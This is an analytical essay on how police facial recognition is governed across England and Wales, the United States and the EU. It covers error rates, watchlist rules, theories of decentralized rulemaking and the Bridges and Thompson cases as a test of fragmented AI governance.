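# Police facial recognition rules in the UK, US and EU as a test of fragmented AI governance

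## How police facial recognition works and who sets its rules

Police facial recognition is the use of software to find or identify people by comparing images of their faces. The software compares a new image, supplied by a camera or an officer, with a collection held by the police and picks out the stored faces that most resemble it. Officers use it to spot wanted people in a crowd, to identify suspects filmed by a shop's camera, and to establish who someone is when that person cannot or will not say. This is harder than unlocking a phone, which checks one face against one stored image, because every extra stored face is another chance of a mistake.

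No single body sets the rules for police facial recognition. In England and Wales, each police force writes much of its own policy. In the United States, cities and states legislate. In the European Union, a shared law forbids some uses but lets each member state opt into exceptions. Decentralized rulemaking like this could have several results. Jurisdictions might learn from the evidence of one another's rules. Police might go forum shopping, which means getting something done through another body or place because the rules there are looser. Or officers might treat like cases differently in different places without a local reason. Which of these happens is relevant to AI more widely, because states, countries and the EU also divide oversight of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a small number of companies build.

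### From a camera to an arrest

Live facial recognition scans people as they walk past a camera. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the national guidance for forces in England and Wales, divides the process into six stages. Before each deployment, officers compile a watchlist of face images for the system to look for. The software turns each image into a template, a set of numbers that describes the features of the face. A camera on a van or a lamppost then films a stretch of pavement. The software finds the faces in the video, makes a template of each one and compares it with the templates on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a higher score means that the two faces are more alike.

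The match threshold is the similarity score above which the software reports a possible match. If all of a passer-by's scores fall short of it, the system deletes the template at once. If one clears it, officers nearby receive an alert that shows the two images. An officer then weighs factors such as lighting and image quality and decides whether to approach the person. The College of Policing's *Terminology*, a glossary to the guidance, calls this check adjudication. An alert alone does not justify an arrest. The officer must still form reasonable grounds, as the Home Office, the British interior ministry, explains in its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

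The police choose the threshold. The Home Office explains in its guide for the general reader, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), that lowering the threshold catches more people on the watchlist but also wrongly flags more people who are not on it, while raising it has the opposite effect. No setting avoids both errors, so in choosing one the police also decide whether the public will see more missed matches or more false alerts.

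### Live, retrospective and operator-initiated use

In live facial recognition, cameras scan passers-by and compare each face with a watchlist in real time. Nearly all of these people have done nothing to attract attention, and most objections from civil-liberties groups are to this form of facial recognition.

Retrospective facial recognition compares a still image, perhaps from CCTV, a dashcam, a doorbell or social media, with a stored database after the event. In England and Wales the usual database is the Police National Database, a library of custody photographs that forces share. The software returns a ranked list of similar faces, a trained operator judges whether any of them is the right person, and an investigating officer checks again and looks at the other evidence.

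The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software behind that database in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). A user searching it can generally set how many candidates to return and a similarity threshold, which is optional. Without a threshold, the software fills the list with lookalikes even when the person in the photograph is not in the database. The laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 faces for its evaluation. The operator's judgement therefore matters more than in live recognition, where almost every comparison produces no alert. Mistakes also affect different people. A false alert from a live camera may lead officers to stop a passer-by, while a false match in a retrospective search implicates someone whose old custody photograph is on file and who may have been nowhere near the crime.

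With operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer who is already dealing with someone photographs them with a phone app and searches the image within moments. South Wales Police and Gwent Police use it. In one Home Office example, officers stopped a 15-year-old they believed to be missing, and the app identified him after he refused to give his name.

Some rules depend on how police use the technology. The College of Policing's guidance covers only live use, not retrospective searches or searches from an officer's phone. EU law treats real-time identification more strictly than later identification.

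### The two error rates

A system can miss a person it is looking for, or it can flag a person it is not looking for. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, put a fraction to each while testing the software that South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) use. In words, for a live system:

True-positive identification rate = people on the watchlist whom the system correctly identifies ÷ all people on the watchlist who pass the camera

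False-positive identification rate = people not on the watchlist for whom the system reports a match ÷ all people not on the watchlist who pass the camera

Mansfield counted passes through the camera's view rather than people, so someone who walks by twice counts twice. For retrospective searches, the rates are calculated per search. The true-positive rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person among the candidates, and the false-positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return someone above the threshold.

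To measure the live rates, the testers sent recruits through the crowd at five real police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, recorded the video, and later replayed it against watchlists of different sizes. At the software's default threshold, the system identified 89% of the recruits who were on the list. The false-positive rate was about 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 images and about 1 in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. Police can therefore also change the false-positive rate by changing the length of the watchlist, which is easy to overlook. Earlier versions of the software did worse, identifying 72% of recruits with a false-positive rate of about 1 in 1,000.

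Even a low false-positive rate can produce many wrong alerts. Suppose that 60,000 people walk past a camera and that 20 of them are on a watchlist of 10,000. At Mansfield's rates, the system would flag about 18 of the 20 and about 10 of everyone else. More than a third of the alerts would be wrong, although the false-positive rate is below 0.02%. That share depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past, which laboratory tests cannot determine.

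Results on the street have looked better than this. The Met counted 12 false alerts in a year when more than three million faces passed its cameras, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. That is about one in 250,000, whereas Mansfield's rate for the longer watchlist would have produced 500 false alerts. The Met usually runs the software at a stricter threshold than the default, which probably explains much of the gap. But a stricter threshold also makes the software miss more wanted people, and deployment figures leave out these misses because nobody records them. The true-positive rate comes instead from staged tests, often run at a different setting from the street deployments.

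The false alert rate also depends on whether false alerts are divided by faces scanned or by total alerts. In the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the Met gave its rate as 0.0003% of all faces scanned. As a share of alerts, it would be far higher. An average can also hide differences between groups. Eight in ten of the Met's false alerts involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small (0.0003% of three million faces is about ten alerts) and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. A sample this small can't show whether the system is biased.

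Retrospective software scores higher in tests. When the National Physical Laboratory used the program behind the Police National Database to search about 180,000 stored images without a threshold, the right person came top of the list in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. A strict threshold eliminated the false positives but lowered the true-positive rate to 91.9%. Most of the test photographs were sharp and well posed. Mansfield, whose own retrospective test produced a perfect score, warned that lower-quality images might not do as well. Frames from doorbell cameras at night are often of lower quality.

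### Three layouts of authority

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police facial recognition in England and Wales; Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate police and legal arrangements. Forces rely on their common-law powers, developed by judges, to prevent and detect crime, and must comply with general statutes on police evidence, human rights, equality and data protection. In the Bridges case of 2020, the Court of Appeal accepted that this mixture gives the technology a legal basis, though it found that South Wales Police had not fully complied with it. These statutes do not specify details such as who may go on a watchlist or where a van may park, so each force states in its own policy when, where and against whom it uses the technology. Under the College of Policing's guidance, each force's chief officers must set the criteria for watchlists, the kinds of place where cameras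 may go and a target false alert rate. The College wants a "national consistency of approach" but accepts in the same guidance that use will vary with local crime and priorities.

In the United States, no general federal statute governs police use of facial recognition, and bills in Congress on the technology have stalled. States have passed their own laws, though much of this legislation concerns business. Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* counted 23 states with laws against the mass collection of biometric data (measurements of the body, such as face templates) by technology companies. State legislatures and city councils limit police use separately, with rules that range from outright bans to conditions on when an officer may search. A city officer may therefore have to follow both a city ordinance and a state statute, while federal agents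 on the same street follow their own agencies' rules. A state can also override its cities' rules, which lawyers call preemption.

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in all member states, bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except for a short list of serious purposes. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by checking them against a database. Police can use an exception only if their member state has passed a law allowing it, and each state may adopt all, some or none of the exceptions. The Act thus sets a floor, a minimum level of protection that member states may exceed but not undercut. Retrospective searches fall under separate, looser conditions.

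The arrangement in England and Wales may not last. In its *Options assessment* (2025), the Home Office called both the law and its oversight a patchwork, and named seven bodies or offices involved in oversight. In November 2026 it announced plans in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) for a specific statute, a legal code of practice that all forces must follow, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force in serious breach. According to the government's consultation response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the watchdog will also take over the functions of existing oversight bodies. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, whose office promotes compliance with the surveillance camera code, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation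 response* (2026). The bill had still to go before Parliament at that point, and none of the proposals bind forces yet. Webster had recently watched live deployments by several forces and seen differences in practice between them.

### How much the police use it

Every force in England and Wales uses retrospective search. Together they run more than 25,000 searches of the Police National Database each month, and the total is higher because some forces also search local collections.

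Live use is newer and is spreading fast. By November 2025, 13 of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales had used it, according to the Home Office. *England* (2026), by the civil-liberties organisation Statewatch, reports that Cambridgeshire, Norfolk and Thames Valley joined them in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to at least 16. It also counts Hampshire as new, although the Home Office had already listed it. The Met, meanwhile, was trying out handheld devices for operator-initiated searches.

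The government drives much of the growth by paying for equipment. It provided ten vans to seven forces in 2025 and promised 40 more in January 2026, for a total of 50, enough for one in every force. The Home Office has since described its investment as tripling the number of vans. Adding 40 would do that only if about 20 were already in use, so the ministry may be counting vans that forces bought themselves. The cameras are no longer mounted only on vans. *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), published in the newsletter Crow's Nest, reported plans for permanent cameras on London's Oxford Street from December 2026.

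Arrest counts are less reliable than van counts. The Met reports more than 2,100 arrests from live facial recognition since the start of 2024. Essex Police scanned 2.2 million faces over 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, about one for every 19,000 scans. Statewatch reports 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026, yet the Home Office attributes 173 arrests to a single London borough, Croydon, between October 2025 and March 2026. The periods only partly overlap, but the figures are hard to reconcile unless the sources are counting different things.

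The scale of use is harder to measure in the United States and the EU. An American total would have to come from thousands of separate police agencies, and no general federal law requires them to report their use. The tools they share give some idea of the reach. Clearview AI, whose service is popular with American police, built its database from billions of face images it collected online without consent. The FBI has run its own national identification system, which includes face images, since 2011. In Europe, the evidence comes country by country. Crow's Nest reported that French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras in October 2026 to identify rioters. That is a number of cameras, not of searches or faces, so it can't be compared with the British figures.

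### The same software under different rules

Police facial recognition suits a study of divided rulemaking because police under different rules often use products from the same few companies. The Met and South Wales Police use NeoFace, from the Japanese company NEC, for all three types of use, and the ten vans introduced in 2025 use the same algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory has tested a second live system for British police, from the Israeli company Corsight (Science & Technology in Policing, *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*). The Police National Database uses software from Cognitec, a German company. A new national matching service will use an algorithm from the French company IDEMIA, whose predecessor, Safran's identity business, worked with Lockheed Martin on the FBI's system. Versions and settings vary, so police on opposite sides of the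 Atlantic share suppliers more than identical programs.

Police forces within England and Wales can be compared more closely. When two forces run the same algorithm and one stops far more innocent people, the algorithm cannot be the whole reason. The other possible causes are the threshold, the watchlist, the choice of street, the officers' conduct and the local population, and rules can govern all of these except the last. The laboratory also tested NEC's and Corsight's live software with the same method and images, which gives regulators a common measure that they lack for many other technologies.

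Even so, similar systems can give very different results for reasons that have little to do with rules. Cameras on lampposts in Croydon town centre scanned almost half a million faces, with one false alert and, by the Home Office's count, 173 arrests. The British Transport Police, who police the railways, spent £320,000 on a London trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. False alerts were equally rare in both places, so they do not explain the gap. The rail trial may have used a different watchlist or a stricter threshold, or fewer wanted people may have crossed the station concourse. Outsiders could not easily find out which, at least for Croydon, because by June 2026 the Met had published its headline numbers but not the full evaluation.

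## What local rulemaking is expected to produce, and how to test it

The best-known argument for letting each place make its own rules is that forces and cities can try different rules, learn which ones work, and all adopt the better ones. This assumes that somebody can explain differences like the one between Croydon and the London rail trial. Otherwise, people simply face different rules depending on where they are.

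### The case for local rules

The argument goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the 1932 U.S. Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. The majority struck down the licence requirement in a 1925 Oklahoma law, which let a state commission refuse a licence to a new ice plant wherever existing plants already met demand. Brandeis wrote that a single state could "serve as a laboratory" and try new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Politicians and scholars later turned this into the slogan "laboratories of democracy".

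Brandeis argued that judges should not stop states or the national government from experimenting. He did not claim, as the slogan suggests, that states would experiment often or study one another's results. His example also suited the claim about risk unusually well. Ice melted in transit and was expensive to ship relative to its price, so each plant served its own area, and a bad ice law in Oklahoma would mostly have hurt Oklahomans. Oklahoma also had experience to draw on, because its regulator had handled ice prices and complaints for 17 years before the law, and Brandeis reviewed that record at length.

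Golden and Levinson, in *Splitting the Atom of False Scientism in Constitutional Law*, object that the laboratory metaphor lends scientific authority to arrangements that are a messy product of history. Unlike scientists, legislatures have no controls or records unless somebody supplies them. Police facial recognition is also hard to confine to one jurisdiction, because a camera scans visitors as well as residents and one agency can search a photograph on behalf of another.

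The economist Charles Tiebout gave a different defence of local government in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), in which differences between places are good even if no one learns from them. He asked how governments can find out which public services people want, when each person has a reason to understate their wishes and let others pay. His answer was that people reveal their wishes by moving house. Each town offers its own mix of taxes and services, and families settle where the mix suits them. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the closer each family gets to what it wants.

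Tiebout's argument needs strong assumptions: people can move freely without worrying about jobs, know how the towns differ, and have many to choose from; no town's services affect another town; and each town has an ideal size that it tries to reach. Bewley (1981) proved in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures* that a rigorous version of the theory works, but only under assumptions so special that they make local public goods close to private ones. When he relaxed them, he found cases in which no stable arrangement existed, or in which another arrangement would have made some people better off and no one worse off.

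Hardly anyone chooses where to live based on the local police force's watchlist policy, and few residents know what it says. Tiebout saw that policing fits his theory badly. He noted that a town suffers when its neighbour enforces the law poorly, and he cited state police and the FBI as signs that some police work needs a larger jurisdiction. Yet he did not think economics alone could justify merging local forces, because one town might get less protection after the merger.

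A weaker version of the argument holds even if nobody moves. Places differ in crime, crowds and what residents will tolerate, and local rules can reflect those differences, which a single national rule would average out. The College of Policing accepts this when it lets forces vary their use of facial recognition according to local crime. But local rules do this only if the people who write them know what residents want and face consequences for getting it wrong.

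### Spillovers and the race to the bottom

A spillover is an effect of one jurisdiction's rule or practice on people in another. A commuter who lives under a strict policy but works under a loose one gets little protection from the strict policy during the workday, and cannot vote where the cameras are. Gerken and Dawson's *Living Under Someone Else's Law* defends spillovers as an essential part of democracy. One of its examples is a Vermont law that required labels on genetically modified food sold in the state, even if the producer had no plant there. Producers subject to such a law know about it and can complain or sue. Most people whose faces a system compares and discards never find out which rule applied to them, so their objections are less likely to reach anyone.

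A more serious criticism of local rulemaking is that jurisdictions compete by loosening their rules. The classic case is company law in the United States, where a business can incorporate in a state where it does little else. Ahdieh (2012) traces the debate to William Cary, who argued in 1974 that states were in a "race for the bottom", weakening the rules that protect shareholders from managers. His main target was Delaware, which earns large fees from incorporations and, in his view, wrote its law to please the managers who choose where to incorporate. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards. Brandeis had made a similar complaint in another dissent, a year after the ice case.

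Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that competition between states is a race to the top. If a state's law lets managers cheat shareholders, investors will pay less for shares in companies incorporated there, and managers will have a reason to incorporate elsewhere. The disagreement depends on whether the people harmed by a lax rule can penalize whoever chose it. Investors may be able to, through the share price. A man whom police wrongly stop after a false alert has no comparable way to penalize the force that chose the threshold, so Winter's argument offers little reassurance about police facial recognition.

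Cary's argument doesn't transfer neatly either. He argues that Delaware loosens its rules because it earns money from the companies that incorporate there. A sheriff who runs a search for a detective in the next city usually earns goodwill at most. Forum shopping can therefore happen without a race to the bottom, since the looser jurisdiction need not have relaxed its rules to attract searches.

### A trial that no force will pay for

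Decentralization may also produce too few experiments. *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman 1980) examines politicians who want to keep office and can copy their neighbours. Whoever goes first bears the cost and embarrassment of a failure, while the others can free-ride by waiting and adopting the successes.

Suppose a trial of a new procedure for handling alerts costs a police force 5 units and has a 0.3 chance of producing a finding worth 10 units to each of the 43 forces in England and Wales.

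Expected gain to one force = (0.3 × 10) − 5 = −2

Expected gain to all forces = (43 × 0.3 × 10) − 5 = 129 − 5 = 124

Running the trial costs 5 and brings a single force an expected benefit of only 3, so no force acting alone would run it. The expected benefit to all the forces together is 129, and if they split the cost, each would pay about 0.12. If every trial has an independent 0.3 chance of success and a second success adds nothing, the forces as a group do best by running ten trials, since the tenth still adds about 5.2 in expected benefit and the eleventh adds only 3.6.

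The case for the trial depends more on whether other forces hear of the result than on how well it transfers. The trial is still worthwhile for the group if each of the other 42 forces gets only 2% of the finding's full value. But if they never hear of the result, the trial is worth only 3, too little to justify running it.

The value of the finding also matters. If it were worth 20 to each force, a single force would expect a benefit of 6 from a trial costing 5 and would go ahead. A second force would benefit from its own trial only if the first one failed, so its expected benefit would fall to 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 and it would wait. The example also treats a failed trial as worthless. If a clear negative result were instead worth 3 to each force, with the finding at its original value, a single force would expect 5.1 and could justify the cost. Police forces that withhold disappointing results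 therefore weaken both the evidence and the incentive to experiment.

The force itself pays for 5. Its budget doesn't include the harm to people whom officers wrongly stop during the trial. A government grant can lower the force's cost, but a grant for camera vans pays for deployment and not necessarily for testing whether it works.

*Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002) finds that free-riding grows with the number of local governments, but with an exception that partly supports Brandeis's case for local experimentation. In the paper's model, the central government tries one policy at a time, while a local government learns more by trying something new than by repeating its neighbour's trial, so free-riding can lead local governments to try a wider range of policies.

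In *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2013), Steven Callander and Bård Harstad study which policies jurisdictions try, as well as how many. Their model has two districts whose preferred policies are a distance h apart. Each district picks a policy to develop, then decides whether to run an experiment at a cost k. The experiment succeeds with probability p, and success raises the policy's value by 1. After both districts see the results, each adopts either its own policy or its neighbour's, and it loses more the further that policy is from the one it prefers.

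The paper's example sets p = 1/3 and k = 1/4. A district with no neighbour would experiment, because the expected gain of 0.33 exceeds the cost of 0.25. A district with an identical neighbour that is already experimenting would wait, because its own success helps only if the neighbour fails, and the chance of both happening is 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.22. Disagreement between the districts restores the incentive, since a district that succeeds can avoid adopting a policy that suits its neighbour better. Both experiment with their preferred policies once h reaches 0.5. When h is between 0.24 and 0.5, each develops a policy further from its neighbour than it would like, so that the neighbour will not want to copy it and will run its own experiment. Over much of this range, both would do better if they moved their policies closer together, because whichever one succeeded would be more useful to the other.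 Below 0.24, only one experiments.

A police force that writes its facial recognition policy only for its own area, with its own definitions and its own way of counting, produces an experiment that other forces cannot use. This problem is more plausible than a chief constable distorting a policy to stop other forces from copying it.

Callander and Harstad then add a central government that lets the districts experiment and afterwards imposes one policy on everyone. This threat can encourage districts to experiment, since each wants its own policy chosen. But the advantage of centralization disappears with many districts, and decentralization always does better once their number reaches 1/p. With p = 0.3 that means four districts, far fewer than 43. This does not settle the matter for the police, because the model assumes that one district alone would find an experiment worthwhile, which is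 not true in the 43-force example, and that the central government never funds a trial. In practice governments do fund trials. Wiseman and Owen (2018) describe rigorous policy experiments that American federal agencies designed and largely ran. A national body can also assign different rules to different places, so variety does not require local control.

### What jurisdictions want to find out

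In *The Perils of Experimentation*, Livermore (2017) doubts these models' assumption that the people running experiments want to know which policy is best. He distinguishes deliberative information, about whether a policy serves the public, from political information, about who supports it and whether it wins or loses votes. In his example, a town bans single-use plastic bags. Other towns can learn whether less plastic reaches the landfill, or whether shops switch to thicker bags that customers also throw away. Councillors elsewhere can learn whether opponents of the ban lost their seats, and bag manufacturers can learn which campaign messages worked. Experiments may therefore leave the public worse off even though they spread knowledge.

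Political information can be beneficial as well as harmful. Livermore examined two federal environmental rules. He saw potential for beneficial political information in the rule on power-station emissions, and a risk of harm in the rule on which waters federal law protects. He did not expect much deliberative information in either case.

A police force with a new camera van may want to know how many wanted people the cameras miss. It will also want to know which arrests make good publicity and on which streets nobody complains. Arrests and complaints are easy to count, unlike missed matches, so a force can gather plenty of experience without learning much about whether its rules are good.

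### Why similar rules do not prove learning

Policy diffusion is the spread of a rule between jurisdictions for any reason. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2004), Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett define it as a process in which one country's policy choice changes the probability that another will make the same choice. They contrast it with independent decisions, such as several countries responding separately to the same shock. Policy learning is narrower and means that a jurisdiction changes its rule because of evidence about how a rule worked, there or elsewhere.

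Scholars usually distinguish four ways that policies spread: learning, imitation, competition and coercion. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, found all four in antismoking policies in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. Cities learned from earlier adopters, competed economically with nearby cities, imitated larger ones and gave way to pressure from state governments. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others.

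Imitation and learning are hard to tell apart in a document because both can produce the same policy. A small police force is imitating if it copies the Met's policy because the Met is large and well known, and learning if it copies the policy because the Met's false alerts fell after adopting it. If a national law makes every force adopt the policy, that is coercion, although ministry officials may have learned something before the law was passed.

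*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) shows why it is hard to tell whether governments are learning from each other. In the model, governments choose between a familiar policy and an untried one. Everyone knows where the policies stand politically, but nobody knows how well the untried one works until a government tries it. Governments can later keep it or go back. The paper compares a version in which governments learn only from their own trials with one in which they also learn from each other's. The two versions look alike in many respects, so much of the accepted evidence of diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. For example, two cities with similar politics and similar crime may reach the same rule separately. One difference is that governments that can watch their neighbours have less reason to go first.

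Gilardi (2010) reached a similar conclusion: scholars had shown convincingly that policies spread, but could seldom distinguish between the possible reasons. Adam (2015), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, simulated 49 states on a seven-by-seven grid. All of them began with the less effective of two policies and could switch at each of ten steps. In one scenario they remembered only their own results, and in the other they gave more weight to their neighbours' results. Adam found that clusters of states with the same policy can look like diffusion where there is none. Frequent reversals under an unchanged government were a more reliable sign that states were learning from one another. He cites Bavaria, where the same conservative coalition introduced university tuition fees and later abolished them. Because a government may also reverse itself when voters are angry, a reversal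 on police facial recognition would not prove learning, but it would be a reason to check the minutes for evidence of it.

### Testing for learning

The laboratory argument holds only if evidence from one jurisdiction changes what another does, which takes five steps.

| Condition | What it requires | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Jurisdictions use different rules or settings | Everyone keeps the supplier's default or copies one template |
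| Measurement | Each one records errors and missed matches as well as arrests | Forces count only successes |
| Publication | Outsiders can see the results together with the rule, threshold and watchlist behind them | Forces release headline numbers alone |
| Comparison | Someone sets the results side by side and allows for differences in crowds and software | Each force evaluates only itself |
| Revision | A jurisdiction changes its rule because of the comparison | Rules stay the same, or change only after a court order, a scandal or an instruction from above |

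The process fails if any step fails. If ten forces use ten different thresholds but count false alerts in ten different ways, nobody learns which threshold is best. The steps can also conflict. Callander and Harstad show that free-riding becomes more tempting when a neighbour's success is easier to copy, so full publication could discourage the trials that supply the results. In the 43-force example, secrecy would not help, because a force that cannot profit from its own trial will not run one either way, but shared funding would. Similarly, in Callander and Harstad's model, payments from copiers to successful innovators can restore the best outcome without central control.

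Revision is the hardest condition to judge. Officials may ignore good evidence from a place whose politics they dislike. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, co-written by Craig Volden, reports a survey experiment in which American municipal officials read about other cities' zoning and home-foreclosure policies and could ask to learn more. Officials who objected to a policy on ideological grounds were relatively unwilling to ask, but emphasising its success, or its adoption by members of their own party, could overcome this reluctance. A test that counts only changed rules will also understate learning, because a force may study its neighbour's results and sensibly keep its old rule. Consultation papers, minutes and dated evaluations can show whether a force that kept its rule had considered the evidence.

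A force that improves its policy after its own mistakes has also learned, but this is weak evidence for having 43 sets of rules, because a national body could have learned the same way from a pilot scheme.

### Testing for forum shopping and inconsistency

Forum shopping occurs when a transaction crosses a jurisdictional boundary because the rules on the other side are different. Suppose a city forbids its detectives to run face searches, and a detective sends a photograph to the county sheriff, who may run them. The detective may have done this because of the ban, but also because the sheriff has a larger database or the two offices have worked together for years. Good evidence of forum shopping would be that requests rose after the ban and went mainly to agencies with looser rules. It would count against forum shopping if requests were just as common before the ban, or went equally to agencies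 with equally strict rules. Missing records are not evidence either way, because the officers who most want to avoid a rule have little reason to record doing so. Forum shopping does not require bad faith, since the city's rule loses its effect even if the officer crosses the boundary openly and lawfully.

Inconsistency is hard to test because researchers must first decide what counts as a local reason for treating like cases differently. A force that polices a major airport can defend a longer watchlist than a rural force can, and poor lighting may justify a different threshold. A difference suggests inconsistency if it follows the preferences of whoever drafted the policy rather than crime, crowds or camera conditions. Researchers could ask several forces whether the same hypothetical person belongs on a watchlist and compare their answers. Ho's *Does Peer Review Work* treats accuracy and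 consistency in decentralized decisions as a central problem for government, and studies whether officials can improve them by reviewing each other's work.

Local preference is the contested reason for local rules. If a city council debates facial recognition in public and votes for a stricter rule than its neighbour, the difference is what Tiebout would have hoped for, and calling it inconsistency assumes that local voters shouldn't set their own rules. A chief officer's unexplained choice has a weaker claim to represent residents. Even a council vote is a poor justification to a visitor who is wrongly stopped, because the visitor had no part in it.

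A single difference in rules can lead to inconsistency, forum shopping and learning. Suppose one county puts people who missed a court date for shoplifting on its watchlist, a neighbouring county does not, and neither can explain why. Their rules are inconsistent. If a detective in the second county asks a colleague in the first to add a suspect to its list, that is forum shopping. If researchers then compare the results of the two lists and one county changes its policy in response, the counties have learned from the difference, even though nobody planned it.

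Learning by experiment requires some inconsistency, because an experiment treats similar people differently on purpose. A police force can defend that in a trial with an end date, a measured outcome and a published result, but not when the difference lasts for years and nobody measures its effects.

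## Rules written by police forces in England and Wales

The separate force policies in England and Wales grew out of a lawsuit against South Wales Police, whose rules were too vague to count as law. Nobody designed the policies as an experiment.

### How a police policy came to do the work of a statute

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and the state may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law". The courts accept that scanning the faces of passers-by is an interference, so the police need a law that allows it. That law need not be an Act of Parliament, but people must be able to find it, understand it and foresee how it could affect them, and it must put real limits on officials. A power fails the test if its scope depends in practice on the wishes of the officials who use it.

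No statute sets such limits for facial recognition, so judges looked for them in police documents. Ed Bridges sued South Wales Police over its cameras, although he was not on a watchlist and officers never stopped him. In 2019 the High Court decided that the force's policies, together with data protection law and a government code on surveillance cameras, set sufficient limits. The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2020.

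In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), the next major case, the judges Holgate and Farbey trace the failure to two gaps. The first was in the rules on who could go on a watchlist. South Wales Police listed suspects, people wanted on a warrant and vulnerable people, which are categories an outsider could check, but it also listed "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. The second was that none of the force's documents gave any criteria for choosing where to put cameras.

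The Court of Appeal objected more to the vagueness of the rules than to the surveillance itself. It judged the effect on Bridges to be negligible, and held that scanning many other people did not give that effect more weight. It considered live facial recognition more intrusive than keeping photographs but less intrusive than keeping fingerprints or DNA, with more intrusive measures needing more precise rules. It treated the immediate deletion of unmatched faces as crucial. It also found that South Wales Police had not done enough to check its software for bias, and so had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups.

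The judges in Bridges accepted that local policies could supply the missing limits, and they declined to write those policies themselves. A force's policy therefore both instructs officers and forms a large part of the legal basis for the scanning. After the ruling, every force that wanted to use the cameras needed written rules on who could be put on a watchlist and where the cameras could be used, but it could decide most of their content.

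National guidance followed from the Surveillance Camera Commissioner in late 2020 and the College of Policing in March 2022. The College's *Watchlist* (2022) allows forces to list people wanted by the courts, suspects, people who would breach bail or a court order by being at the location, missing people at increased risk, and anyone who presents a risk of harm to themselves or others. The last category is broad because harm can include financial loss from fraud or a threat to national security, although officers must support each entry with intelligence.

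The guidance also allows forces, in exceptional cases, to put people who have done nothing wrong on a watchlist. In one of its examples, CCTV of a gang knife attack shows the faces of bystanders but not of the attackers, so the police may list the bystanders to find them and ask what they saw. Forces can use images from private companies or individuals if the authorising officer, who approves each deployment, agrees.

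All of this is advice. The College's categories are examples of what a force policy might contain, and each force makes the final choice.

### The stop at London Bridge

On 23 February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras near London Bridge station mistook Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, for his brother, who was on the watchlist. A court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breaching his bail, and he had originally been accused of seriously assaulting Thompson.

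Officers doubted that Thompson was the right man but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, the stop lasted more than 20 minutes, and officers inspected him for scars and tattoos. They eventually confirmed his identity from police records about his brother and a picture of his passport on his phone.

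The software mistook one brother for the other, an understandable error that an officer's check is supposed to catch. The officers had doubts early but carried on. A more accurate algorithm might have prevented the alert, but better rules for officers would have shortened the stop.

Three weeks later, on 14 March, the Met decided to review its policy. In May, Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch, sued. The Met asked to pause the case while it finished the review. It accepted that some passages were unclear and could make its approach look more permissive than it intended. It published a new policy on 11 September 2024. The claimants then withdrew their challenge to the old policy, on terms that included a payment to Thompson, so no court ruled on the policy in force when officers stopped him. They challenged the new policy instead.

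The Met had decided on the review ten weeks before the claim, so Big Brother Watch is only partly right to present the new policy as an achievement of the lawsuit. The Met did remove associates from its watchlist categories, as the group reports. The group also reports that the Met removed victims and people at risk of harm, but the Met may still list vulnerable people, and victims of serious crime, when it has specific intelligence that they are likely to be near the cameras. The Met's categories are now narrower than the College's national guidance requires.

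### Who and where under the Met's new policy

A Met deployment must fit one of three permitted purposes, which the force calls use cases, and follow that use case's rules on watchlists, images and location. An authorising officer must find the deployment proportionate, and the Met must tell the public about it.

| Use case | When it applies | Who may be on the watchlist | Where cameras may go |
|---|---|---|---|
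| A. Hotspots | Crime is high or rising fast, or missing people are likely to be there | For crime: suspects in the types of offence common there, suspects in serious crime, people the courts want, and people under certain court orders or supervision. For missing people: everyone the Met is trying to find | In the hotspot, or on access routes within about 300 metres |
| B. Protective security | Officers are protecting critical national infrastructure, or a public event that intelligence suggests is under threat | Among others, people with terrorism convictions, suspects whose offences threaten public safety, and people a court has barred from the area | Within about 300 metres of the site, or at the nearest transport access points |
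| C. Specific intelligence | A particular person is likely to be at a particular place | Suspects in serious crime, people the courts want, some supervised offenders, missing or vulnerable people, and victims of serious crime | That place |

The Met used the second of these at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 and for a few hours at Heathrow Airport that November. The lawsuit focused on crime hotspots.

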